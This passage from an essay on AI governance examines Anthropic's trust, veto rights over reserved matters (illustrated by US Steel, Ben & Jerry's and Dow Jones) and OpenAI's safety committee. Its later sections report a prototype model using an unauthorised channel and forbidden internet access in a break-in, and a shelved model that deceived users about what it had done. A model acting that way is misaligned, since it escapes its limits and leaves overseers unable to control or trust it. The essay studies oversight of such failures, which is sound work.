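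The additional approval seems to involve the company's employees, who receive Class E stock. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), published a month before the filing, described the planned employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). These accounts best fit a process in which the board's nominating committee can contest some of the trust's appointments and removals, and employees then decide the matter by vote.

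None of these accounts describes what happens by default if the employees side against the trust. The previous director might stay on, or the seat might stay empty until the trust proposed someone acceptable. If the seat stayed empty, an objection alone would keep the trust at three votes until the dispute ended.

The nominating committee's membership makes this more awkward. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to put independent directors in charge of nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic counts as one because the trust can choose most of its directors. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust's power over the board therefore legally allows her to sit on a committee that may be able to challenge the trust's choices.

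An employee vote on directors would give the trustees, who answer to very few people, a reason to choose directors whom the staff respect. Employees also know what the company is doing, and many of them presumably joined because of its mission. But those who own shares gain when a profitable product comes out on time, and employees work for the executives whom a new director might want to restrain. If the trust wanted to replace a director in order to slow a launch, its opponents could appeal to voters whose money and careers depend on the result.

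### What must Anthropic tell the trust?

According to loops, the trust was entitled before the flotation to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares.

If it comes early enough, this notice gives the trustees time to act through the board. They can check with their directors that they have understood the company's proposal and, in an extreme case, replace a director before the vote.

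### Can the trust block anything itself?

Accounts differ on how much power the trust has over company decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says that the trust can block important decisions. Popular AI reports that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Some of the confusion may arise because Anthropic calls the trust's notice rights "protective provisions", a term that investors in private companies normally use for vetoes.

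The two accounts are compatible, because the trust can block a few things without managing the company. Its directors can vote down proposals that need the board's approval. Before Anthropic went public, its charter prevented anyone from converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares without the trust's consent. The trust also has a say over Anthropic's models in one situation.

That power comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. As Sharma describes it, the company assesses the risks in a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment and the resulting plans for developing or releasing models are adequate. But both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add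 relatively little to the risks that other companies' models already pose.

This is a well-chosen veto over a reserved matter. A company under commercial pressure will be especially tempted by the argument that its competitors are doing it anyway, which can justify almost anything in a race. The trustees have no financial stake in the race, so they can judge the argument more calmly.

Whether the veto applies, however, depends on the company's reasoning rather than on how dangerous the model is. Suppose Anthropic has a model that could help people attack computer networks. If the company argues that a rival already sells something equally capable, the trust must approve the report. If it argues that its own safeguards make the model safe enough, the decision stays with the two executives, even if the safeguards are doubtful. The company writes the report, so its managers have some choice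 over which argument to emphasise. The veto is also set by company policy, which is normally easier to change than a charter.

### How much does the trustees' advice count?

Kahn reports that the trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks and its effects on society. The trustees also speak publicly, as in the trust's commentary at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

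Private advice from the trustees may achieve more than any formal power, because they can give it while the company is still deciding. Executives also have a reason to listen to them, since the trustees choose most of the board. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether the advice changed anything, because a company that restricts a release after consulting the trustees may have planned to do so anyway.

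The trustees' backgrounds affect how useful their advice can be. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four trustees serving in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety, whereas the original five included Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group. Two of the four also run other organisations. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. Trustees like these are well placed to judge whether executives are behaving responsibly, but they must depend heavily on the company's own experts to judge whether a particular model is dangerous.

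### Who has the last word on a release?

According to the prospectus, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examines each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and the company decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee this work. KSL lists its members as Narasimhan and Liddell, who both appear to hold trust seats.

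Stokel-Walker found the prospectus unclear about who has the final say over a powerful but potentially dangerous model. The Responsible Scaling Policy normally leaves the decision on risk to the two executives. Sharma asks how the company would resolve a disagreement among management, the board and the trust, and who would make sure it had the necessary approvals before going ahead.

Under company law, the board can overrule the chief executive, so four directors could stop a release. But they would have to learn of the danger before the launch, call a meeting in time and all vote the same way.

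## How do minority seats with vetoes over named matters work?

A mission body with a veto can stop a decision on its list of reserved matters even if it holds only two of nine board seats and loses every vote there. It therefore does not need four directors who all vote the same way. The company keeps control of all matters not on the list.

No leading AI developer is known to rely mainly on minority seats with vetoes over named matters. OpenAI's foundation has six approval rights, but it also appoints the whole board. Anthropic's trust can veto a few things, but only in addition to its four board seats. The evidence therefore has to come from other industries. A steelmaker, an ice cream brand and a newspaper publisher have all operated under vetoes meant to protect something other than profit, with very different results.

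### What the agreement has to settle

Suppose a foundation holds two of nine seats and a veto over the first release of any model that crosses a set capability threshold. The agreement has to define the reserved matter precisely enough that both sides know when the veto applies. This is hard even for factories. S&P Global (2025) reports that US Steel's charter forbids the company to close, idle or sell certain plants without consent but makes an exception for temporary idling, so someone has to judge when idling is no longer temporary. An AI company would have the same problem with the word "release", which might include a preview for fifty customers or use by the company's own staff.

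The agreement also needs to set how early the company must notify the foundation and what it must send. A launch date is of little use without the test results. A deadline for the foundation's answer is fair to the company, because otherwise a slow or understaffed foundation could block a product by never replying. The deadline should run from the day the foundation has all the papers, or the company could use up most of the time by sending them late.

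The veto terms have to specify what happens if the foundation doesn't respond and what happens if it refuses. If silence counts as consent, a foundation with no staff may lose its veto by missing a deadline. If the foundation refuses and the two sides never agree, the project may stop for good or the old arrangement may continue. Some contracts send such a deadlock to a mediator or arbitrator.

The two seats mainly give the foundation early warning. Management gives formal notice when it already has a proposal, but board papers may show a product taking shape months earlier. Because the foundation's directors owe the company a duty of confidentiality, the agreement should specify what they may pass on. The foundation should hold the veto, rather than these directors.

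### When is a veto worth having?

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, showed how to value a veto. In their model, an official proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a level fixed in advance. When that level is bad enough for voters, the official can get them to accept a budget far from the one they want.

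The same reasoning applies to a company and a mission body that must agree on how many months of safety testing a model gets before release. Suppose the company wants 1 month and the mission body wants 6, and each dislikes a month too many as much as a month too few. The company makes the only offer, and the mission body accepts any offer it likes at least as much as the default outcome.

Suppose refusal leads to 9 months of testing, perhaps because the agreement then sends the model to an outside laboratory. Nine months is 3 more than the mission body's ideal of 6, so it will accept anything from 3 to 9 months, and the company offers 3.

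If refusal leads to no testing, because the company may then release the model anyway, the mission body would rather accept 1 month than get none, so the company offers the 1 month it wanted. The company also offers 1 month if refusal leads to 12, because the mission body would rather have 5 months too few than 6 too many.

In general, if refusal leads to *q* months, the company offers 6 − |*q* − 6| months, or 1 month if that is larger.

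| Months of testing if the mission body refuses | Offers it would accept | What the company offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 12 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 only | 6 |
| 9 | 3 to 9 | 3 |
| 12 | 0 to 12 | 1 |

A mission body with a board majority that votes together would set 6 months whatever the default. A veto helps the mission body only if the default is between 1 and 11 months, and it works as well as a majority only if the default is 6 months.

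Refusing can also harm the mission body. A refusal may scare off a lender, start a public quarrel or drive away staff, and a mission body that owns a quarter of the company bears part of the financial loss. Suppose refusing is as bad for the mission body as an outcome one month further from its ideal. With a default of 9 months, it would then accept 2 months instead of holding out for 3. If refusing is as bad as two months, it would accept 1, and the veto would be worthless.

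A safety veto written as a flat ban, under which a model stays unreleased for as long as the mission body refuses, can therefore get the mission body less than a milder clause, even though it looks tougher. If the mission body thinks the model would do a lot of good after six months' testing, it may find an indefinite ban worse than a hasty release. The company knows this and can offer very little. The mission body would get more from a clause that requires, for example, six months of independent testing if the two sides cannot agree within thirty days.

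The model leaves out some things that help the holder of a veto. Real companies come back with new proposals, so a mission body that refuses once may get a better offer next time. A company unsure how far it can push may also offer extra to be safe. But the model also assumes that the mission body knows it wants 6 months. In practice the company understands the risks of its own AI system better, and it could persuade a poorly informed mission body that 2 months is enough.

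### US Steel and the threat of a veto

Governments have usually taken golden shares in companies they were privatising or thought strategically important. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) cites Britain's share in the defence company BAE Systems and France's in Thales. The United States had almost no experience of them until June 2025, when Nippon Steel of Japan agreed to one to win approval for its purchase of US Steel.

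The US government received one share of Class G preferred stock in U.S. Steel, with no economic value. *‘Golden share’ in U.S. Steel gives Trump extraordinary control* (Swanson and Hirsch) reports that the president can appoint one of the three independent directors and approve or reject the other two. The charter also lists nearly a dozen things the company cannot do without consent. These include cutting the investment that Nippon had promised, moving the headquarters, closing or idling plants, sending production or jobs abroad and buying competing American businesses (Associated Press, *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have*, 2025).

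Swanson and Hirsch report that Nippon wanted the government's influence to expire after three or four years, but the government insisted on a permanent share. Some of the protections are still temporary. The one for the Granite City plant in Illinois ends on 18 June 2027, and the one for the other plants ends in 2035.

The first test of the golden share came within three months. In early September 2025, US Steel told the 800 workers at its Granite City plant that it would stop processing steel there in November but keep paying them. Fortune (2025) reports that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick learned of the plan, he called the company's chief executive and said that he would not allow it and that President Trump would use the golden share. The company reversed its decision within days.

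By the White House's account, the threat of a veto was enough. In Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025), it said it had intervened "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". Nobody has published a formal refusal, and US Steel would not discuss the matter, saying only that it had found a way to keep supplying the plant. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, nevertheless counts this as a veto in action.

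The bargaining model explains why the threat was credible. If the government refused, the plant would keep running, as the government wanted. Refusing also cost it almost nothing because its share earned no profits. A foundation trying to stop an AI company from weakening its safety policy would be in a similar position, since the old policy would stay in force if the foundation refused. A foundation trying to delay a launch would have a harder time, especially if it owned stock.

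The golden share may not deserve all the credit, because its holder also sets tariffs on imported steel and can put pressure on US Steel in many other ways. A foundation that telephoned a chief executive with the same message could rely only on its veto and the courts.

The early-warning part of the arrangement was barely in place. The president did not appoint the government's director or name an official to exercise the vetoes until 20 November 2025, two months after the company's reversal (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation Senior Vice President*). Lutnick apparently managed without a director on the board, but 800 workers already knew about Granite City, and an AI company can make a dangerous decision that far fewer people know about.

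The government also could not have used its veto to make the company restart a blast furnace at Granite City and hire about 400 people to support it, as the company did in March 2026. U.S. Steel's *U. S. Steel Restarts Granite City’s Blast Furnace B* (2026) attributes the decision to customer demand. When the company announced the plan in December 2025, it did not address the plant's future after 2027, according to NPR Illinois (2025).

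The steelworkers' union found another gap. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) points out that the golden share covers jobs that go overseas but not those that go to another state. The company could therefore honour every item on the list and still move work to non-union American plants, which had been one of the union's main objections to Nippon's takeover.

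The *Harvard Law Review* comment argues that vetoes have an advantage over fixed prohibitions because the company can later persuade the holder that circumstances have changed. This flexibility is useful in AI, where a rule written around last year's models may soon make no sense, but it also makes the protection depend on whoever holds the veto. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, told Bloomberg Law that the share would give the union real leverage under a consistently pro-union president and was otherwise "a wild card".

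US Steel's charter addresses that problem in an unusual way, by naming Donald Trump. While he is president, it requires his consent or that of his designee. Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce departments decide. The charter also bars people connected with Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace US Steel's management, from serving as the designee. A mission body could similarly bar a competitor's employees, or the company's own, from exercising its veto.

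### Ben & Jerry's and the owner's way round

Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. The founders had made the company known for its political campaigns, which the merger agreement tried to preserve. Ben & Jerry's kept its own board, with a majority of independent directors who chose their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive after consulting the board.

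The independent directors outnumbered Unilever's on the subsidiary's board, so this is not quite the minority form. But they did not run the business, and in practice they had something close to a veto over a subject, "the social mission", rather than over a list of decisions.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever disagreed, and in June 2022 it sold the Israeli business to the local licensee, who could then keep selling there. Ben & Jerry's independent directors sued to stop the sale, arguing that it needed their consent. A federal judge in New York declined to block it because they had not shown that it would cause harm a court could not remedy later. The two sides settled that December.

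Unilever had bypassed the board. The independent directors could object to what Ben & Jerry's did, but they had no power over the licensee. An AI company could similarly license a model to a partner and let the partner release it.

Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever a second time in November 2024, accusing it of blocking the company's public statements about Gaza. It later also accused Unilever of suppressing criticism of President Trump and removing the Ben & Jerry's chief executive without the promised consultation. Unilever rejected the accusations. If they are true, Unilever ignored the board, and the board's remedy was to start a case that would take years.

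Ben & Jerry's changed owners before the case was over, when Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum said the independent chair, Anuradha Mittal, no longer met the criteria to serve, and a new nine-year term limit forced out other long-serving independent directors. *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit* (Mishra, 2026) describes the people behind the suit as former independent directors.

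On 21 August 2026, a federal judge dismissed most of the Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Claims about payments and governance survived, and Magnum replaced Unilever in the suit (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026). Ten days later, the brand announced three new independent directors with backgrounds in fields such as civil rights and free speech (Mirza, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*, 2026).

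The quarrel has since become personal, with Magnum accusing Mittal of having been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). Co-founder Ben Cohen had already said in June that Magnum was destroying the brand by stopping it from criticising Trump. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's remained a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum*, 2026). The Ben & Jerry's Foundation said in July that its funding had been cut, which Magnum disputes (Harvey, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026).

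Magnum may be right about Mittal, and a nine-year limit is normal for independent directors. But the independent directors were supposed to choose their own members, and the company they were meant to restrain changed the conditions for serving. The new directors may be just as stubborn as the old ones. Still, a mission body that wants to keep its veto needs to control who exercises it, and needs its own money for lawyers.

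The vagueness of the mandate caused much of the damage. People can check whether a named plant has closed, but almost any decision about selling ice cream can be described as either part of the social mission or operations. Cohen, quoted in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), sees the dispute as being about "whether it will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with". That reasonably describes a mission, but it is too vague to define a reserved matter, as "safety" would be.

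### Dow Jones and the editor who resigned

Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation agreed to buy Dow Jones, the publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, in the summer of 2007. The Bancroft family, which controlled Dow Jones, worried about the paper's independence, so the deal created a special committee of five outsiders. News Corporation needed the committee's consent to appoint or remove the *Journal*'s managing editor, who ran its news coverage, or the head of its editorial page.

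The veto was well drafted on paper, because it covered a few named jobs and nobody could dispute whether the managing editor had changed. The takeover closed in December 2007.

In April 2008 the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned. He said the new owners should choose their own editor, and he took a consulting role with News Corporation. The committee learned of this only after he had agreed to go, and complained publicly that the company should have told it sooner. In May it approved Robert Thomson, Murdoch's choice, as managing editor.

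News Corporation did not formally dismiss anyone, so it never asked for consent to a dismissal. Murdoch had accepted a similar restriction when he bought *The Times* of London in 1981. He could not dismiss the editor without the approval of independent directors. The editor, Harold Evans, resigned under pressure a year later.

A resignation also changes what happens when the committee uses its veto. If the committee had refused to let News Corporation dismiss Brauchli, he would have stayed, which presumably would have suited the committee. Once he had resigned, it could reject a successor to hold out for a better candidate, but it could not reinstate him, and the newspaper would have no permanent editor in the meantime.

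An AI company's head of safety could leave in the same way, with a generous payment and a promise to stay silent. A better clause would treat any departure as a removal until the mission body had interviewed the person in private. It could also name the deputy as the temporary replacement, so that a long disagreement would not leave the job empty or filled by management's candidate.

### Does it matter whether the veto is in the charter?

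US Steel's vetoes are in its charter, while the protections at Ben & Jerry's and Dow Jones came from contracts made when the companies were sold. Three cases are too few to show that this explains the difference in results, particularly since the US government held the charter vetoes, but Delaware law does treat charter vetoes and contractual protections differently.

The leading dispute concerned Moelis & Company, an investment bank. When it went public in 2014, it signed an agreement requiring the prior consent of its founder, Ken Moelis, for eighteen kinds of action, which covered most of a board's important decisions. A pension fund that owned stock sued in 2023. In February 2024, the Delaware Court of Chancery held the consent rights invalid because they violated the rule that the board manages the company.

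The court objected more to the document containing the vetoes than to the vetoes themselves. The rule allows for exceptions in the charter, and the court observed that Moelis & Company could have achieved most of what it wanted by putting the terms there, or by issuing its founder a single preferred share that carried them, known as a golden share.

Many companies had similar contracts, and the legislature acted within months. Section 122(18) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, in force since August 2024, lets a company agree with current or prospective stockholders not to take certain actions, or to take them only with a named person's consent. Directors still owe their ordinary duties when they sign such a contract and when they decide whether to perform it.

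In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the pension fund had waited too long to sue. The court did not decide whether such vetoes had been valid under the old law. That question hardly matters for new agreements, because section 122(18) now permits these vetoes. But the section covers contracts with stockholders, so a mission body with no stock would be wise to obtain at least one share.

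A veto by contract is lawful in Delaware, but it is weaker than one in the charter. If a company breaks a contract, the mission body can ask a court for an order to stop it, as the Ben & Jerry's directors did, or for damages. Damages are not much use to a body that wanted to prevent a release. An act that violates the charter can be void, so a buyer's lawyers, who will read the charter before a sale, will be reluctant to close without the required consent.

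The charter is also a public document, so outsiders can see what the mission body may refuse. Changing it normally requires votes by both the board and the stockholders, and a class of stock votes separately on changes that would harm its rights. By contrast, the two parties to a contract can change it privately between themselves.

A charter veto can still fail through poor drafting. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court considered preferred stock whose holders could vote on harmful changes to its terms, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The company planned to merge into a subsidiary whose charter lacked those terms. The court held that the preferred stockholders could vote on the merger, but only because the quoted words were in the charter. Without them, a company can sometimes use a merger to remove rights that it could not remove by amending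 its charter.

Contracts are better than charters for details, such as a long testing procedure that will be out of date in a year. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), for instance, has an approval right that rests on contract. A sensible arrangement would put the veto, the default outcome and the protection against mergers in the charter, and the notice and testing procedures in a contract that can't be changed without the mission body's consent.

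### What a list of safety vetoes might contain

The list below is an example for an AI company whose mission body holds two board seats and a golden share. Each default is one the mission body could accept, so that refusing would not hurt it more than giving in.

| Reserved matter | Default outcome if the two sides do not agree | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| First release of a model above a set capability threshold | Six months of testing by an outside laboratory, then release with the safeguards it recommends | Models just below the threshold; tests that fail to bring out what a model can do |
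| Wide use of such a model inside the company, including for AI research | Use continues only in a restricted test environment | Access that grows a few people at a time |
| Any change that weakens the company's safety policy | The old policy stays in force | A looser reading of the same words; failure to follow the policy |
| Transfer or licence of a powerful model to another organisation | No transfer | Theft; staff who leave with the knowledge to rebuild it |
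| A cut in the share of computing power reserved for safety research | Last year's share continues | Ordinary product work relabelled as safety research |
| Departure of the head of safety, whether by dismissal or resignation | The deputy takes over until the two sides agree on a successor | A head of safety who keeps the title but loses all influence |
| Sale or merger of the company, or any change to this list | No sale and no change | A deal in which another company hires most of the staff |

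The largest omission from these vetoes is a model that turns out to be dangerous after its release. The company can keep selling it without making a new decision, so the mission body has nothing to veto. One remedy is to make each consent expire after, say, twelve months, or as soon as the company learns of a serious incident. The company would then need new consent to keep selling the model, and the mission body could withdraw it by refusing. But much of the burden would fall on customers who had built products on the model, and knowing this, the mission body might renew its consent against its better judgment.

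## What can a mission committee do?

A veto holder has to wait for the company to propose something. Between proposals, a standing committee can look into how the company works, but what it can do about a problem depends on its powers. Some committees can only advise the board or the managers, who may ignore them. Others can also demand documents and report what they find. The most powerful can stop certain decisions by withholding approval.

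OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began in 2024 as an advisory committee and now has an approval right. French law provides for a weaker kind of committee, which can investigate and report but cannot block anything.

### The French mission committee and Danone

Since 2019 a French company has been able to call itself a *société à mission*, or company with a mission, if it writes social or environmental objectives into its articles of association. It must also set up a mission committee that is separate from its board and includes at least one employee. A company with fewer than 50 employees can appoint one person instead of a committee. The committee may make any check it thinks useful and obtain any document it needs to follow the company's progress. It reports to the shareholders' meeting each year.

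An independent body also checks, normally every two years, whether the company is meeting its objectives. If it is not, anyone with an interest in the matter can ask a court to make the company stop using the title. Far more people can sue under this rule than in Delaware, where only stockholders with a substantial stake can enforce the duties of a PBC. But the company can lose only the title. The committee cannot block a product or a sale and has no say over who sits on the board.

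Danone, the dairy and bottled water group, became the first listed company to adopt the status in June 2020, with more than 99% of votes in favor. Emmanuel Faber, its chair and chief executive, told shareholders that they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that a company's social responsibility was to increase its profits. Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, chaired the new mission committee.

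Faber lost his job less than nine months later. Two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, complained that Danone was doing worse than its competitors and called for new leadership. On 1 March 2021 the board decided that Faber should step down as chief executive but stay on as chair. On 14 March it removed him from both posts.

The mission committee had no vote on the board's decision to replace Faber. It could have asked whether a change of leadership would put Danone's objectives at risk, and given shareholders its view in its next report. It could not have delayed the decision, objected to a successor, or stopped the plan to cut up to 2,000 jobs that Faber had announced in November 2020.

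The chief executive's removal does not necessarily mean that the committee failed. Its job was to monitor the objectives, not to protect the man who had proposed them, and Danone remained a *société à mission* after he left. A board can reasonably decide that someone else would pursue the same mission more competently. But investors who wanted Danone to abandon its mission could have removed him in the same way, and the committee could only have reported on it.

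Anthropic's safety and risk committee, by contrast, is part of the company's own board. It isn't publicly known to have the power to block a release by itself, but its members are directors, so they can take a concern to the full board and vote on it there.

### How OpenAI's committee gained its powers

OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024 and gave it 90 days to make recommendations to the full board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors who led it, so he was helping to judge the safety of his own company's work. It became an independent oversight committee that September, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair, and Altman left the committee.

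The 2025 restructuring made the SSC a committee of the OpenAI Foundation rather than of OpenAI Group, the company that builds the models. This keeps the committee inside the organisation whose directors owe their duties to the mission, but a Foundation committee has no automatic authority over OpenAI Group's staff. The memorandum with the California Attorney General therefore provides for a contract in which OpenAI Group gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over its safety and security actions.

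Nearly the same people run both organisations, so they could easily change this contract. The memorandum makes that harder by requiring OpenAI to promptly send the Attorney General the contract and any material amendment, and requiring the Foundation to give notice before it materially changes the committee's authority.

The SSC can also require safeguards or halt a release when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets those thresholds. A model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. OpenAI writes these rules and can revise them, so a committee bound by them would depend on the company it oversees. The rules also concentrate on a few fields, such as biology and cyberattacks, so a model could stay below every threshold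 and still habitually deceive its users.

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the SSC oversees those decisions. Not For Private Gain found that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so the framework did not mention the committee's power to stop a release.

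The memorandum also describes the committee's power in two slightly different ways, as a right to approve releases and as a power to halt them. Under an approval right, the company has to wait until the committee agrees. Under a power to halt, the company may release a model unless the committee intervenes, so a model could be released because the committee was busy or had not heard about it.

### The delays that Kolter described

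In November 2025, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever delayed a model, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He answered publicly in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions its requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed the model. He said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

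This is much stronger evidence of a working check than there is for the Foundation's six approval rights, which it has never visibly used to refuse anything. Kolter's mention of a "final review" also suggests that OpenAI normally waits for the committee before it releases a major model. If so, the committee's approval right works in practice, and OpenAI does not treat the committee's silence as consent.

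The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. If a release has to wait for the committee's review, the committee can slow it down by asking a question the company cannot yet answer, without accusing the managers of recklessness or announcing a refusal. The delay also gives the company a reason to run the relevant test earlier next time.

But in the published testimony, Kolter did not name the models or explain the delays. A delay could mean a three-day wait for a missing chart or a three-month wait while engineers repaired a dangerous model. It is also unclear whether either formal request came after October 2025, when the new contract replaced the old arrangement.

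The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee enough to do what it asks, which is how a good approval right ought to work. It may also mean that the committee has asked only for delays that managers could easily accept. Kolter spoke of requesting delays, whereas the memorandum lets the committee require them. No known case has shown what happens when the committee firmly refuses a release that the company wants.

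### What did the committee know about the Hugging Face incident?

The SSC usually intervenes when it is asked to approve a model's launch. That power was of little use in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

The committee's authority covers model development, so it could presumably have demanded safer tests if it had known about the danger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that staff first saw signs of the problem in late May, when one team noticed a model communicating through an unauthorised channel and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with the server crash in early July did not understand how serious this was, and the company did not connect its models to the break-in until 20 July.

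If those leaders did not understand the danger, the committee probably did not know about it either. The first public sign of its involvement came on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident and said it was regularly briefing the SSC on new security controls. A spokesperson quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) said the committee was overseeing the company's review.

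About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the first evidence that the committee knew anything. OpenAI may have told it sooner, but has not said so publicly. The company's August summary of what went wrong does not mention the committee.

Kolter's right to observe OpenAI Group's board, and to receive any additional safety information the board gets, might not have helped, because a warning that stays with one engineering team does not reach the board. The committee would need a separate reporting rule. For example, staff might have to tell the chair within a day whenever a model gained access to something it was not supposed to be able to reach.

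OpenAI has since tightened its procedures. It is writing clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, who can stop a test or training run, and who can approve a restart. After one of the most serious automatic alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

Part-time directors cannot make decisions that fast, and it would be a mistake to make engineers wait for them. A restart is less urgent, so the committee could leave the power to stop a test with staff and require its own consent before testing resumes in serious cases. In July, the decision to resume testing would then have gone to people who had not spent the previous three days trying to get the system working again.

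### Who slowed down Astra?

The committee might also seem to deserve credit for OpenAI's decision to slow work on Astra, its next major model. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI became worried about the model only weeks later.

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could no longer rule out a Critical level of ability in cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

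OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) later disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. By 1 September it had restarted the run and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release.

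| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did | Who explained it publicly |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | The company |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week training pause; kept its largest planned run on hold | The company and Altman |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | The company |
| 1 September | Judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release | The company |
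| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version | The company's head of safety systems |

The public evidence suggests that management made the decision. The *Preparedness Framework* gives such decisions to OpenAI's leadership, and the company's August and September posts about Astra refer throughout to what "we" decided, without mentioning the SSC. Altman himself defended the slowdown, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

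The committee may have pressed for the pause in private. It was already receiving briefings on security, and managers might have acted first because they expected it to object. Still, the slowdown mainly shows that OpenAI's managers were willing to delay a model that summer, and does not show that the committee could have forced them to.

An independent judgment would have been particularly useful before Astra's release. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, because the existing version did not set out safeguards for such models. Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI therefore judged its safeguards sufficient by a standard it was still working out. The SSC presumably reviewed the model before its September release, if the practice Kolter described still applied, but OpenAI has not published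 what the committee concluded.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra raises the same question. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that it did not tell people about some things it had or had not done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the difficulty to a trade-off between keeping a model within the limits of its task and stopping it from giving up too easily.

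Deception of this kind illustrates why the SSC's power extends beyond the company's thresholds, since a new version can become less honest without becoming any better at cyberattacks or biology. Here the company appears to have stopped the release without needing an order. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. A public decision by the SSC would have only partly answered that objection, because the committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company.

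### A broad subject and no known staff

Kolter told O'Brien that the committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues". His examples included biological weapons, cyberattacks, the theft of a model and the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. The committee had four members in November 2025.

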